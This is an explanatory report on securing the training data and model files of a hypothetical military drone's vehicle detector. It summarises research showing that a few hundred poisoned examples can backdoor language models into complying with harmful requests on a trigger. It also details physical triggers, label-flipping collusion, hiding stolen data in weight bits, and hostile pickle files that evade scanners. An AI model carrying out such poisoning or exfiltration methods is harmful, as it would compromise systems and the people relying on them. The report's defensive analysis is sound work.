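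The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a piece of text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as noticeable damage, and they saw rises of more than 200.

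Souly and colleagues then tried the same attack while further training a finished model, which is closer to how Dunlin's maker works. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text alone. A backdoor in Dunlin might not weaken this way, because each retraining uses the accumulated data, including any poisoned pictures nobody has found. The researchers studied only a few simple behaviours and did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training that a commercial language model receives.

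### Results for object detectors

Poisoning an object detector looks harder. Dunnett and colleagues compared earlier attacks, which change only the training data, with their own, which also changes the training program. They used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and three common detector designs. In one set of tests, they tried to make the detector mislabel any object with the trigger.

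| Detector | Data-only attack: false name appears | Data-only attack: true name also appears | Attack on training too: false name appears | Attack on training too: true name also appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99% | 76% | 99% | 3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99% | 45% | 99% | 3% |
| DINO | 99% | 58% | 97% | 2% |

Earlier researchers had counted the data-only attack as a success whenever the false name appeared. But the detector often drew two boxes on the same object, one with the true name and one with the false name. On Dunlin's screen, a vehicle would be marked both "truck" and "missile launcher", which would probably make an analyst look more closely.

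The data-only attacks were also inconsistent at making detectors miss objects. One of them succeeded on 98% of objects with the DINO detector but only 29% with FCOS. The attack that included the training program succeeded on 97% to 98% with all three detectors. Adding many more poisoned pictures did not fix the older attacks' failures.

On these results, someone who controls the training run in Millrace is more dangerous than someone who can only change pictures in Overlook, and the two should get different technical ratings. When the attacker controlled training, DINO's score on ordinary pictures fell from about 50 to 44, which an engineer with a clean model for comparison might well notice. FCOS lost only about one point.

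Liezenga and colleagues tested a case closer to Dunlin's task. They collected a small set of images of military vehicles, added visible patches to some of them and trained a detector on the images. The attack could work only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they doubted that it would be practical.

This may not contradict the language-model result, because a small dataset can't show whether an attack needs a large share of poisoned pictures or just a few hundred. Adding 250 poisoned pictures to 1,000 clean ones, for example, would make them a fifth of the total. Repeating the vehicle experiment with the same number of poisoned pictures and far more clean ones would help distinguish the two possibilities. Liezenga and colleagues call for large, representative military datasets for further work on the risk.

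### What doesn't carry over to military data

The figure of 250 belongs to language models and to particular triggers. I would not expect it to hold for Dunlin.

Researchers also put their poisoned examples directly into the training set. An intruder in Overlook would have to hope that an officer clears the altered clips, that the maker selects them and that Oxbow's staff label them in a way that helps the attack. The intruder couldn't test the attack on the maker's model first, either.

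The enemy also needs a trigger that is a real object, such as a printed panel on a vehicle's roof, because they can't edit the live picture from Dunlin's camera. Dunnett and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that had learned a digitally added trigger responded less reliably to a physical one. Dunlin would see the panel from above, at changing distances, perhaps muddy or in shadow.

Military data favours the attacker because some classes contain few examples. Suppose only 2,000 of Dunlin's million clean pictures show missile launchers. Adding 250 poisoned launcher pictures would contaminate 0.025% of the dataset but 11% of the launcher class. Having the poisoned pictures concentrated in a small class also makes inspection feasible. At ten seconds a picture, one person could inspect all 2,250 launcher pictures in a little over six hours, whereas the whole dataset would take about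 2,800 hours.

### What a hash can prove

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued *AI Data Security*, guidance on protecting training data. It recommends using cryptographic hashes to check that nobody has altered the data in storage or in transit. A cryptographic hash is a kind of checksum designed so that it is practically impossible to find two files with the same value.

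As with a model file's checksum, a matching hash proves that a clip has not changed since the maker hashed it, but not that it was sound at the time. A clip altered before hashing would pass every later check, and so would misleading photographs that a RoadPix user uploaded and the maker then downloaded.

Hashes do help protect public datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Anyone who buys an expired address can replace the pictures there. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues drew attention to this danger in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. NSA estimates that gaining enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. If the curator publishes a hash of each original picture, anyone downloading it later can reject a replacement.

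Hashes don't help when an attacker edits a public site shortly before someone takes a scheduled copy, because the hash is then computed from the altered version. Dunlin's maker would face this problem if it downloaded from RoadPix on a predictable date each quarter. NSA suggests that sites vary the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

### Access, signatures and snapshots

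An administrator who can alter a clip may also be able to replace its recorded hash. A digital signature protects against this because producing a valid one requires a secret key. NSA wants the original data signed, every revision signed by the person who made it, and the history kept in a ledger that allows additions but no deletions. Even a harmless crop would be recorded as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the engineers should stop the run and audit the data.

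A signature shows which key signed a change, but the key's owner may be dishonest or the key may have been stolen, so limiting write access still matters. The Department of Defense tailoring guide calls for authentication, provenance, configuration, physical and audit controls on training data, and for documentation of the data's origin and reliability. These measures would have helped with the weak access records at Advana, but they would help less if a reconnaissance unit unknowingly uploaded footage of a scene the enemy had staged.

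Versioned snapshots, which preserve the exact dataset behind each model, are most useful after something goes wrong. If Dunlin's April version misreads covered launchers and the January version doesn't, investigators can start with the pictures that arrived in between. They can also retrain from the January data. But if the bad pictures arrived two years ago, every recent snapshot contains them.

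### Filtering out suspicious pictures

Provenance records can't show that a picture is misleading, so somebody has to examine the pictures themselves. NSA recommends using software to find statistical outliers before every training run. Liezenga and colleagues found the existing methods inadequate for patches in military pictures and built their own. Their program compresses and reconstructs slices of each picture. It reconstructs unfamiliar patches less accurately than ordinary scenery, so a large error marks a picture as suspicious. The method performed better than the alternatives they tried, but it is designed to detect patches and may miss tampering that uses an ordinary sight, such as a canvas cover over a launcher.

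Pictures of rare targets are also outliers, so a filter that discards every outlier might discard the few good pictures of a new launcher, which are the ones Dunlin most needs.

Filters can also flag far more clean pictures than poisoned ones. In a set with a million clean pictures and 250 poisoned ones, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 225 poisoned pictures and 10,000 clean ones. A reviewer would find about one poisoned picture in every 45 flagged, and some of the poisoned ones might look normal.

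NSA offers two further remedies that depend on how the attack works. One is to add clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this, since 250 poisoned documents kept their effect as the clean text grew more than twentyfold. The other is to combine several models and take their consensus, since poison may reach only some of them, but this works poorly if all the models learned from Overlook.

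A filter may defeat an attack even if it misses some poisoned pictures. In the example it leaves 25, and in the language-model experiments even 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. Vehicle detectors may have a similar threshold, but the experiments on them have not established where it lies.

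## What can a labelling contractor change?

A filter that looks for odd pictures cannot detect a false label on genuine footage. Oxbow's staff write the labels for the Dunlin drone, so they could supply false ones without breaking into anything.

### From a frame to a label

In the Dunlin example, the maker sends Oxbow a batch of frames with written instructions. The instructions list the vehicle types labellers can choose from and settle awkward cases, such as whether to box a vehicle when only its bonnet shows, or what to call a missile launcher with no missile on it. Three labellers label each frame without seeing one another's work, and the majority answer is used. A supervisor decides any case the vote doesn't settle. The labelling platform, the software that hands out frames and stores answers, then exports the results to Millrace.

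| Point of entry | What an adversary there could alter | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller | Boxes and types on the frames they receive | A few frames, if others vote too |
| The instructions | What counts as each type, or as a vehicle at all | Every frame that anyone labels afterwards |
| A supervisor | Rulings on disputes, and often who gets which frames | Disputed frames, or any frames the supervisor chooses |
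| The platform | Votes, assignments, instructions and exported files | The whole batch |

The maker can shorten the last row by taking back only the labels from Oxbow and attaching them to its own copies of the pictures, whose hashes it can check.

### Wrong labels and missing boxes

The simplest attack, called label-flipping, replaces a correct label with a wrong one, such as "truck" for a missile launcher. If people collude to flip half the launcher labels, scoring the model separately on each type of object should reveal the damage, as long as the test labels are correct.

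A careful labeller would flip only some labels. Labellers can't add a trigger to a picture, but they can use something already in the footage as one. Suppose 200 of Dunlin's 2,000 launcher pictures show a canvas cover. Labelling just those 200 as trucks could teach the model the same false lesson as the RoadPix photographs, but from real military footage, though it is unknown whether 200 would be enough.

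Leaving out the box around a launcher is less conspicuous than labelling it "truck". Training normally treats anything outside a box as background, so the unboxed launcher becomes an example of background. The omission is also easier to excuse, because anyone can miss a vehicle under trees, while labelling an obvious launcher as a truck is harder to explain.

### Altered instructions

An adversary who edits the instructions doesn't need a dishonest labeller. If the adversary adds a rule to ignore any vehicle under a cover, honest labellers won't draw boxes around those vehicles, all three votes will agree, and a reviewer working from the same instructions will pass the result.

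Labelling firms have left such documents exposed. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes how Scale AI, a large labelling company, kept confidential training materials for three clients in Google Docs that outsiders could open. Some of the files were editable. Business Insider discovered the exposure, which involved commercial projects. It matters to a working group even if nobody changed the files. The group should ask where Oxbow keeps its instructions, who can edit them, and whether the maker compares the version in use with the one it approved.

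### Theft of the data

An enemy can learn from stolen data what the Army can see from the air and which vehicles it is looking for, even though the theft does not change the model. If the enemy also had the labels, it could train a substitute for Dunlin's model and test camouflage on it.

Labellers have to see the data to label it, so the first risk is that they see sensitive information. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots found real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

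The second risk is a break-in, possibly through software the firm didn't write. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, covers a breach at Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data. Attackers had planted code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers download millions of times a day, to steal passwords and other credentials. Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

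What the thieves took is less certain. Nolan reports that an extortion gang claimed up to four terabytes, while The Record reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Reports that the stolen data included clients' datasets remain unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor in response, according to a news extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. For Dunlin, the breach means that Oxbow's row in the attack surface table needs to include the libraries Oxbow's platform depends on.

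### Who has labelled military imagery

Maven, which the Pentagon ran until NGA took it over in 2022, first used anonymous crowd workers to label its images. Google held a contract on the project, and in October 2017 it sent raw overhead images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, according to emails obtained by The Intercept (2019). CrowdFlower split such jobs into small tasks for people who signed up online. Google's engineers improved the instructions over the following month as results came in.

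An account executive at Figure Eight confirmed the company's role and said the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, though this doesn't establish that anyone in Russia labelled a Maven image. The workers' ignorance of the client would not have stopped an intelligence service that already knew who the client was. Google had confirmed its work for the Defense Department to Fortune (2018), but its confirmation did not cover the crowd workers.

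The present arrangement is very different. In September 2024, NGA advertised a labelling contract called Sequoia. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date, worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years, with a single winner. Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020 that handles classified data, won the contract. The award came in September 2025, for three years plus a four-year option (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). The company's partners include BAE Systems, the satellite firm Vantor and Whiteboard Federal (Breaking Defense, *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*).

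Sequoia serves several NGA programmes and the wider Department. One vetted contractor is easier to inspect than a crowd of labellers, but corrupting its instructions or platform carries the same risk as corrupting a shared store of footage.

The list of firms has also kept growing. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a subcontractor, Seekr, will supply AI agents to speed up labelling and quality checks, so a working group that mapped the labelling firm in 2025 would have to map it again.

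### Three votes on every picture

Majority voting is a defence against dishonest labellers as well as careless ones, and its strength is easy to calculate. Let *f* be the share of the labelling pool that colludes. If the platform picks three labellers at random, the chance that exactly two are colluders is 3*f*²(1 − *f*), because there are three ways to choose the honest one. The chance that all three are colluders is *f*³. Colluders therefore hold a majority with probability

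3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³

For *f* = 5% this comes to 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725, or 0.725%.

| Colluding share of the pool | False labels per 100,000 pictures, one labeller each | With three votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | about 30 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 725 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,800 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,400 |

The table assumes that colluders lie every time and that honest labellers never err. If honest labellers also mistake 5% of launchers for trucks, their mistakes sometimes match a single colluder's false label, and the share of launchers labelled as trucks rises from 0.725% to about 2.7%. A dishonest supervisor who rules on every split vote does more damage, because one colluder on the panel is enough to create a split. The share is then 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%.

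The formula also requires each vote to come from a separate person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in false accounts on a commercial labelling platform, so one buyer might hold two of the three votes. Votes from copies of the same AI agent aren't independent either, since the copies tend to make the same mistake.

Above all, the formula assumes that pictures are assigned to labellers at random. If so, colluders who make up 5% of the pool would win the vote on roughly 14 of Dunlin's 2,000 launcher pictures, which is probably too few to be useful. But if Oxbow has 200 labellers, ten of them colluders, and sends military vehicles to a specialist team of 20, all ten colluders might get onto that team. In that case, *f* would be 50% for the launcher pictures, and the colluders would win about 1,000 of the 2,000. Someone who controls the assignments needs only two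 colluding accounts to win all 2,000.

It is sensible to send hard frames to specialists or to let people choose work they are good at, but either practice can give an attacker many frames of the same kind, which random assignment prevents. The working group therefore needs to know how the platform assigns frames and who can override the assignments.

### Hidden checks and expert review

Labelling firms can mix in pictures whose correct label they already know. A labeller who deliberately mislabels a share *q* of pictures will fail at least one of *k* such checks with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With 50 checks, someone who mislabels 10% of pictures has a 99.5% chance of failing at least one. But an honest labeller with a 5% error rate has a 92% chance, so the firm has to tolerate a few failures, and a dishonest labeller can stay within that tolerance by mislabelling pictures at a low enough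 rate.

Hidden checks are much less likely to catch a labeller who lies only about covered launchers. Covered launchers appear in only 200 pictures in a million, so 50 checks that mirror the whole dataset have about a 1% chance of including one. Oxbow could deliberately add covered launchers to the checks, but somebody would first have to think of covers, and labellers may come to recognize the few examples available.

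Honest mistakes also make deliberate mislabelling harder to detect. Edwards gives Enabled Intelligence's accuracy standard as 95%. If that allows one wrong label in twenty, a batch of 100,000 labels could pass with 5,000 errors, which could include all 725 of the colluders' false labels.

For an expert reviewer, the difficulty is instead knowing where to look. Checking the pictures labelled as launchers is quick, but it won't find a launcher that was relabelled as a truck. If Dunlin's dataset has 300,000 pictures labelled as trucks, inspecting them all at ten seconds each would take about 830 hours.

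An expert could find most of the mislabelled launchers by reviewing only the pictures labelled "truck" on which one panel member answered "launcher". Under random assignment, 98% of the panels that colluders control still include one honest labeller, who will have given that answer. If honest labellers mistake a truck for a launcher 1% of the time, the expert would have about 8,900 pictures to review, or 25 hours' work. This works only if Oxbow delivers every individual vote to the maker, not just the majority answer, and the expert shouldn't work for Oxbow. The review fails when all three panel members collude, or when an intruder in the platform rewrites the votes.

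All these figures are calculated from simple assumptions, and real labellers may behave differently. A test team could measure detection directly by having a few trusted labellers flip chosen labels in a practice batch, then counting how many of them Oxbow catches.

### What vetting adds and costs

Open platforms struggle to control who is working. According to documents described by Futurism, contractors on a Scale AI project for Google in 2023 and 2024 submitted gibberish and wrong information, often got paid for it, and in some cases came back after being removed. Those contractors apparently wanted money, and an adversary with better reasons to stay unnoticed would be harder to catch.

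Background checks and work in a classified facility tie each account to a known person who can lose a clearance or go to prison. These measures should reduce *f*, and the facility makes it harder to carry footage out. They do little about honest mistakes or a bad instruction, and a cleared employee can still be disloyal.

The Department of Defense tailoring guide would hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organization that uses the AI, and it includes personnel screening among its priorities for model development. But its list of seven roles essential to a model's security includes data scientists, lawyers and end users, not labellers. A programme office would therefore be wise to require screening of Oxbow's staff in the contract.

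Vetting limits the workforce. Enabled Intelligence's chief executive told Technical.ly in 2022 that classified or sensitive information can't go overseas, which rules out the cheapest labour. The company had 25 people then. That year the Governor of Virginia announced that the company would spend $1.4 million on more than 10,000 square feet of classified and unclassified space and create 117 jobs, which is about $12,000 a job, excluding wages and clearances. By October 2026 it had 150 employees in the state, according to a county development notice carried by Newsroom America.

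Labelling a million pictures, with three votes each at one minute a vote, would take roughly 50,000 hours. If 150 people each labelled for six hours a day, they would need about 56 working days. That is nearly the whole of Dunlin's three-month retraining cycle, and they would have no time for any other programme while they did it. An open platform with 5,000 people working an hour a day would finish in ten days.

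A programme can save time by sending only some of the work to cleared staff. For Dunlin, cleared staff might label all the Army's footage and recheck any RoadPix picture in which a labeller saw a military vehicle, while a cheaper firm labels ordinary cars and trucks. That firm could still hide a launcher by having all three of its labellers call it a truck, so cleared staff would also need to check a random sample of the objects it labelled as trucks.

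## What happens when training data moves between unclassified and classified networks?

Cleared labellers may work on a classified network, but the RoadPix photographs and the Millrace training environment are on unclassified ones, so some of the Dunlin drone's data has to cross between them. It usually crosses through a cross-domain solution, which is a controlled device or service that passes data between networks of different classification. An adversary could use this transfer to introduce bad data or extract secrets.

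### Why data moves both ways

Much of what goes into a military model starts out unclassified, including commercial imagery, training code and pretrained models. To combine these with secret footage, an organization has to move them onto the classified network, because moving the footage to an unclassified network would expose it.

The Pentagon already uses commercial models on classified systems, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A senior official told reporters in September 2026 that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. Although these are general-purpose models rather than vehicle detectors, the switch shows that changing suppliers can bring new weights onto a classified network.

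Other material moves from classified networks to unclassified ones. A developer with no classified laboratory needs labels and performance reports to fix its model, and a unit without classified equipment needs a model it is allowed to handle.

Suppose the Army has infrared footage that no officer can clear for release. It sets up a classified network where engineers train Dunlin's existing model further on that footage. They also need 40,000 labeled RoadPix photographs and the current weights from Stockroom, the maker's model registry.

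### The routes across

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) directs organizations to choose from an approved list of solutions, and to use a centrally run service if one meets the need. The photographs would typically cross in five steps:

1. The data's owner specifies which file types may cross, in which direction and with what structure.
2. The maker's engineers copy the photographs and a file of labels from Millrace to the sending side.
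3. Filters check each file against the specification and may rebuild it.
4. A one-way link carries the accepted files to the classified side.
5. Software there reassembles the files, and the Army's engineers load them onto the training network.

According to *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*, a guide from the vendor Owl Cyber Defense, a one-way transfer ends the network connection on the sending side and starts a new one on the receiving side. Some products use an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no data can travel back. This protects secrets on the classified network, but it also means the sender gets no acknowledgement. If the filters reject 1,200 of the 40,000 photographs, someone on the classified side has to notice the gap. An adversary could exploit this by damaging a few hundred launcher image files so that the filters discard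 them.

Staff can also carry data across by hand. Under the policy, an authorizing official (the person who accepts a system's security risk) must approve the use of removable media, or delegate that approval to an officer of at least colonel's rank or an equivalent. Only designated staff may make the transfers, and they must mark and account for the discs or drives. At two megabytes each, Dunlin's photographs would fill about 115 CDs. The map should therefore include these staff and the computers they use to scan files and write discs.

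Automated services are replacing some manual transfers. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a cloud service that links the unclassified and classified sides of a Defense Information Systems Agency software factory as a faster alternative to burning CDs. The Army issued a policy on such services in January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*.

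The weights from Stockroom can take the same routes, but they need their own filter rules. A serialized model, which is a model saved to a file for another program to load, can contain code that runs on loading. Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) propose treating such files with content disarm and reconstruction, which takes a file apart and rebuilds it without the dangerous parts. A webinar from the vendor Everfox, *Secure AI Data Aggregation and Model Transfer*, covers bringing both training data and model files into classified environments.

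### What the filters can stop

The Department's policy defines filtering as inspecting data in transit to determine whether it meets preset rules. NSA's "Raise the Bar" strategy aims to make cross-domain solutions harder to defeat. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page, the strategy applies to every solution that protects US classified information and to those that companies sell for export. The page lists architecture, monitoring and filtering among the subjects of its standards. De Silva's briefing identifies a July 2022 version of the design requirements and describes NSA's role in running a uniform security testing programme. Owl's guide adds two design principles: developers must build each filtering function independently, so that one flaw doesn't defeat them all, and no data may bypass the filters.

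These measures protect the receiving computers. For example, a malformed picture might crash the program that opens it, or the file might contain a program hidden after the picture data. A filter can remove both dangers by decoding the picture and writing a new file from the pixels. But the new file shows the same scene, so it would have the same effect on a model trained on it.

| Problem in Dunlin's shipment | Likely result | Reason |
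|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a malformed header | The filter rejects or repairs it | The structure breaks the rules for that file type |
| Program hidden after the picture data | The filter removes it | The rebuilt file contains only the picture |
| Script in place of a vehicle type in the label file | The filter rejects it | The value is not on the permitted list |
| Missile launcher with the label "truck" | It passes | "Truck" is a permitted value |
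| Painted stripe that acts as a backdoor trigger | It passes | The stripe is ordinary picture content |
| Weights that contain a backdoor | They pass | The numbers are in a valid format |

An organization could add a detector for poisoned images where data passes between the networks, but it would perform poorly on rare targets, as it does when scanning stored data.

Rebuilding a picture may weaken some triggers by accident. Shrinking a photograph from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide reduces a 10-pixel patch to about three pixels, and compression can blur a faint pattern. A canvas cover over a launcher, used as a trigger, would survive both. An attacker who knows the filter's settings could also test triggers in advance and keep the ones that survive.

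Shrinking an image can even help an attacker. The simplest way to reduce a picture to a third of its width and height is to keep one pixel in nine. An attacker who alters just those pixels can make a different picture appear at the smaller size. A reviewer might then approve a full-size photograph of a truck while the model trains on something else. Resizing methods that average neighbouring pixels make this harder.

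A programme could test the filter on a practice dataset. Engineers would add a known trigger to several hundred pictures, then train one model on the unfiltered pictures and another on the filtered ones. If the trigger works on the first model but not the second, the filter helps against that trigger at those settings.

### Secrets in the weights

The Department of Defense cross-domain policy describes a "reliable human review" for transfers from a higher classification to a lower one. Someone who knows the subject checks that the material meets the security rules. A reviewer reading a performance report can see that a line such as "misses 80% of launchers under canvas" would help the enemy. But a detector might have 25 million weights, and nobody can tell by reading them what they reveal.

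A detector can reveal secrets without a sophisticated attack, because its file often includes the list of vehicle types it can identify. An entry for a secret new launcher would show that the United States knows about it. NIST (2025) lists several privacy attacks on trained models. In membership inference, an attacker determines whether a particular picture was in the training data. Property inference reveals something about the dataset as a whole, such as whether it includes infrared footage. Data reconstruction recovers the training examples themselves, and NIST has published pictures that Haim and colleagues' attack extracted from a trained model. Their demonstration used small networks and small training sets, so it is weak evidence about a detector trained on a million frames.

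An adversary could also hide data in the weights. Kegelmeyer (2019), in slides from Sandia National Laboratories, lists a model's parameters and labels as ways to smuggle out training data. For example, an adversary could alter the training code before it moves to the classified network, so that it writes pieces of the secret footage into the last 8 of each weight's 32 bits. This would change each weight by at most about 0.003%, too little to affect the model's score noticeably. With 25 million weights, it would store 25 megabytes, or about 250 compressed frames. The adversary would never need access to the classified network, because a copy of the weights would leave it with the finished model, and the adversary might be able to recover that copy from a crashed Dunlin.

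The Department of Defense tailoring guide calls for manual and automated code reviews when material moves between environments, and those reviews might catch the altered program. Engineers could also erase the hidden frames in this example by saving the weights at 16 bits instead of 32 before release, but that would not remove anything the model had memorized in training.

### How to classify a trained model

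There appears to be no public official rule on whether weights trained on classified data are classified. A March 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to environments not accredited for it. The notice advises agencies to involve their classification staff in decisions about AI, but gives no rule for weights. The tailoring guide mostly leaves differences in classification aside, but it calls for classification authorities and data owners to discuss aggregation, the risk that a collection of data reveals more than its separate parts.

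Everforth ECS, a contractor, argues that a model trained on sensitive data inherits the data's classification. ECS would allow downgrading only in rare cases, after adversarial testing and technical evidence that the model no longer reveals the restricted element. This is a company's opinion, but it is a sensible default while nobody can reliably measure what a model leaks. It is also expensive, because every Dunlin with the infrared model would become a classified item that its unit had to guard and, after a crash, try to recover. The opposite policy depends on tests that can't prove much, since a team that fails to extract a picture has shown only that its own methods failed.

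Language models make the problem more pressing because ordinary use can lead them to repeat what they have learned. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the Pentagon plans to have companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, The Decoder reports, models could read classified data but not learn from it. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a shared model could give staff information they lack the clearance to see. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told Fortune (2026) that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Dunlin's detector returns only boxes and vehicle names, so its ordinary output reveals much less, and the main risk is that someone obtains the file.

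A programme can settle how its own model's weights are classified in its security classification guide, which specifies what information is classified and at what level. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) covers how to write one. The working group should ask for an entry on weights before the first classified training run. Otherwise, the engineers will have a file they don't know how to mark.

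### Records lost at the crossing

When a filter rebuilds a photograph, the file's hash changes, so a signature on the original no longer matches. The filter may also strip any record of origin stored in the file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes cryptographic records that can reveal tampering with datasets and models, but these records are useful on the classified network only if the transfer preserves them or creates new ones.

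Suppose the maker discovers in May that one RoadPix account uploaded 300 misleading photographs and deletes them from Millrace. The classified training network still has its copies, with new hashes and perhaps new file names. Without a record that connects the two sets, the Army's engineers can't tell which 300 of their 40,000 pictures to remove.

Rebuilding a picture during transfer changes its hash, so the new hash no longer matches the original record. To keep the two linked, the sender could include a signed list with each shipment, giving every picture's identifying number, original hash, source and uploader's account. A plain list in a fixed format should be easy to filter. On the classified side, software would add the new hash beside the old one. This fits NSA's advice to sign every revision of training data, since a rebuilt picture is a revision.

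A warning about a bad picture can be sent up to the classified network by the same route. Sending one down is harder. If the Army's engineers find the problem first, someone has to review their message before it leaves the classified network. The message may also be classified, for instance if it explains which secret footage exposed the error. Meanwhile, the maker might keep training with the bad pictures.

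### Who sees the whole path

The Department's 2025 guidebook for operational cyber testing lists cross-domain solutions among the components that testers should identify when scoping a test. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* reports that a presidential memorandum also requires defence and intelligence agencies to inventory them. A working group can therefore ask for an existing list, and should then follow the data in both directions from each crossing on Dunlin's path.

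Official approvals won't necessarily connect where the photographs came from with how the Army will use them. Under the cross-domain policy, an authorizing official decides whether a solution may operate, and a separate Department-level body decides whether data may flow through it. Millrace and the classified training network may also have different authorizing officials. Millrace's official could approve the export of the photographs without knowing how the Army will train on them, and the classified network's official could accept them as filtered files without asking who uploaded them to RoadPix.

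The policy also lets a new customer join a central service without further approval if the service's configuration and authorization stay the same. A service that already transfers photographs for analysts to view could therefore start carrying training data without anyone reconsidering the risk of poisoning.

Testers can check the whole path by sending a test batch of harmless pictures, some mislabeled and some corrupted. They would count how many arrive, how many the filters reject and how many the Army's engineers can trace to their source. At least one tester would need access to both networks, because the logs from one network may not be enough to match each RoadPix upload to its training picture.

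## What can go wrong with stored model files and registries?

The Dunlin drone's maker runs a model registry called Stockroom, which supplies both the weights that fly on the drone and the weights that the Army copies to its classified training network. An adversary who can change the files Stockroom distributes can alter the weights without tampering with the pictures, the labels or the transfer between networks.

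### What a registry does

Teams use a registry to share and deploy models (*Model Lake*, 2025). MLflow, a free program that many companies use for this, also records training experiments and packages models for delivery (*How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, 2026).

Stockroom's entry for version 14 of Dunlin's model might hold the weights, a checksum, the list of vehicle names, the test score, a link to the training run and the name of the official who approved it. It might also have a label such as "approved for flight". Deployment tools can fetch whichever version has that label, so when the programme office moves it to version 15, the tools fetch that version at the next download without being changed.

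Four different things can go wrong here, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

| Failure | Possible effect on Dunlin | Does a scan for hostile code find it? | Does the checksum from training reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in a model file | An attacker controls the computer that loads the file | Often | Yes, if someone added the code after training |
| Altered weights in a clean format | The model misses certain vehicles | No | Yes, if someone altered them after training |
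| Swapped version label or approval | Ground stations receive an old or rejected version | No | No, because the old file matches its own checksum |
| Theft of the weights | The enemy can test camouflage on the real model | No | No |

### Why loading a file can run a program

Python, the usual programming language for machine learning, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that these instructions can import and call nearly any function available to Python on that computer. This makes it possible to rebuild complicated models, but it also lets an attacker create a file that runs operating-system commands, for instance to steal passwords or gain remote control.

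The commands run with the permissions of whoever loaded the file, before the model has processed any pictures. For Dunlin, that person could be an engineer in Millrace, a tester checking the new version or a soldier at a ground station. The model may work perfectly afterwards, so a good test score doesn't show that the file was safe to load.

In September 2022 Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, released safetensors, a file format that stores the weights without any instructions for Python to execute. The loading program therefore has to get the model's structure, meaning the code that determines how the weights fit together, from somewhere else. If the maker downloads that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights, running it carries the same danger.

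Pickle remains common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories relied on pickle, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer publishers seem to prefer safer formats, but the lower figure is little help in estimating how many people still download the older files.

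Object detectors are among the harder models to load safely. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loader that blocks any function outside a short list, and its developers made it the default in late 2024. Kellas and colleagues tried the loader on 51 models from YOLOv11, a popular family of object detectors, and it loaded none of them. An engineer with a deadline might well turn the restriction off. It would be safer to open such a file once on an isolated computer, save its weights as safetensors and admit only the converted file to Stockroom.

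### What file scanners miss

Kellas and colleagues also compared four tools, including their own, on 84 hostile and 252 harmless model files. Scanners inspect a file and flag suspected threats, while restricted loaders block forbidden instructions from running.

| Tool | How it works | Hostile files it let through (of 84) | Harmless files it flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches for functions on a list of dangerous ones | 9 | 16 |
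| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches its behaviour | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Permits a short, fixed list of functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permits the functions that a model's own library needs | 0 | 51 |

Five of the files that ModelScan missed used dangerous functions that weren't on its list, and three loaded further hostile content from elsewhere. ModelTracer did not count reading and writing files as suspicious. It also has to load a file to watch it, so a tester should run it only on a disposable computer.

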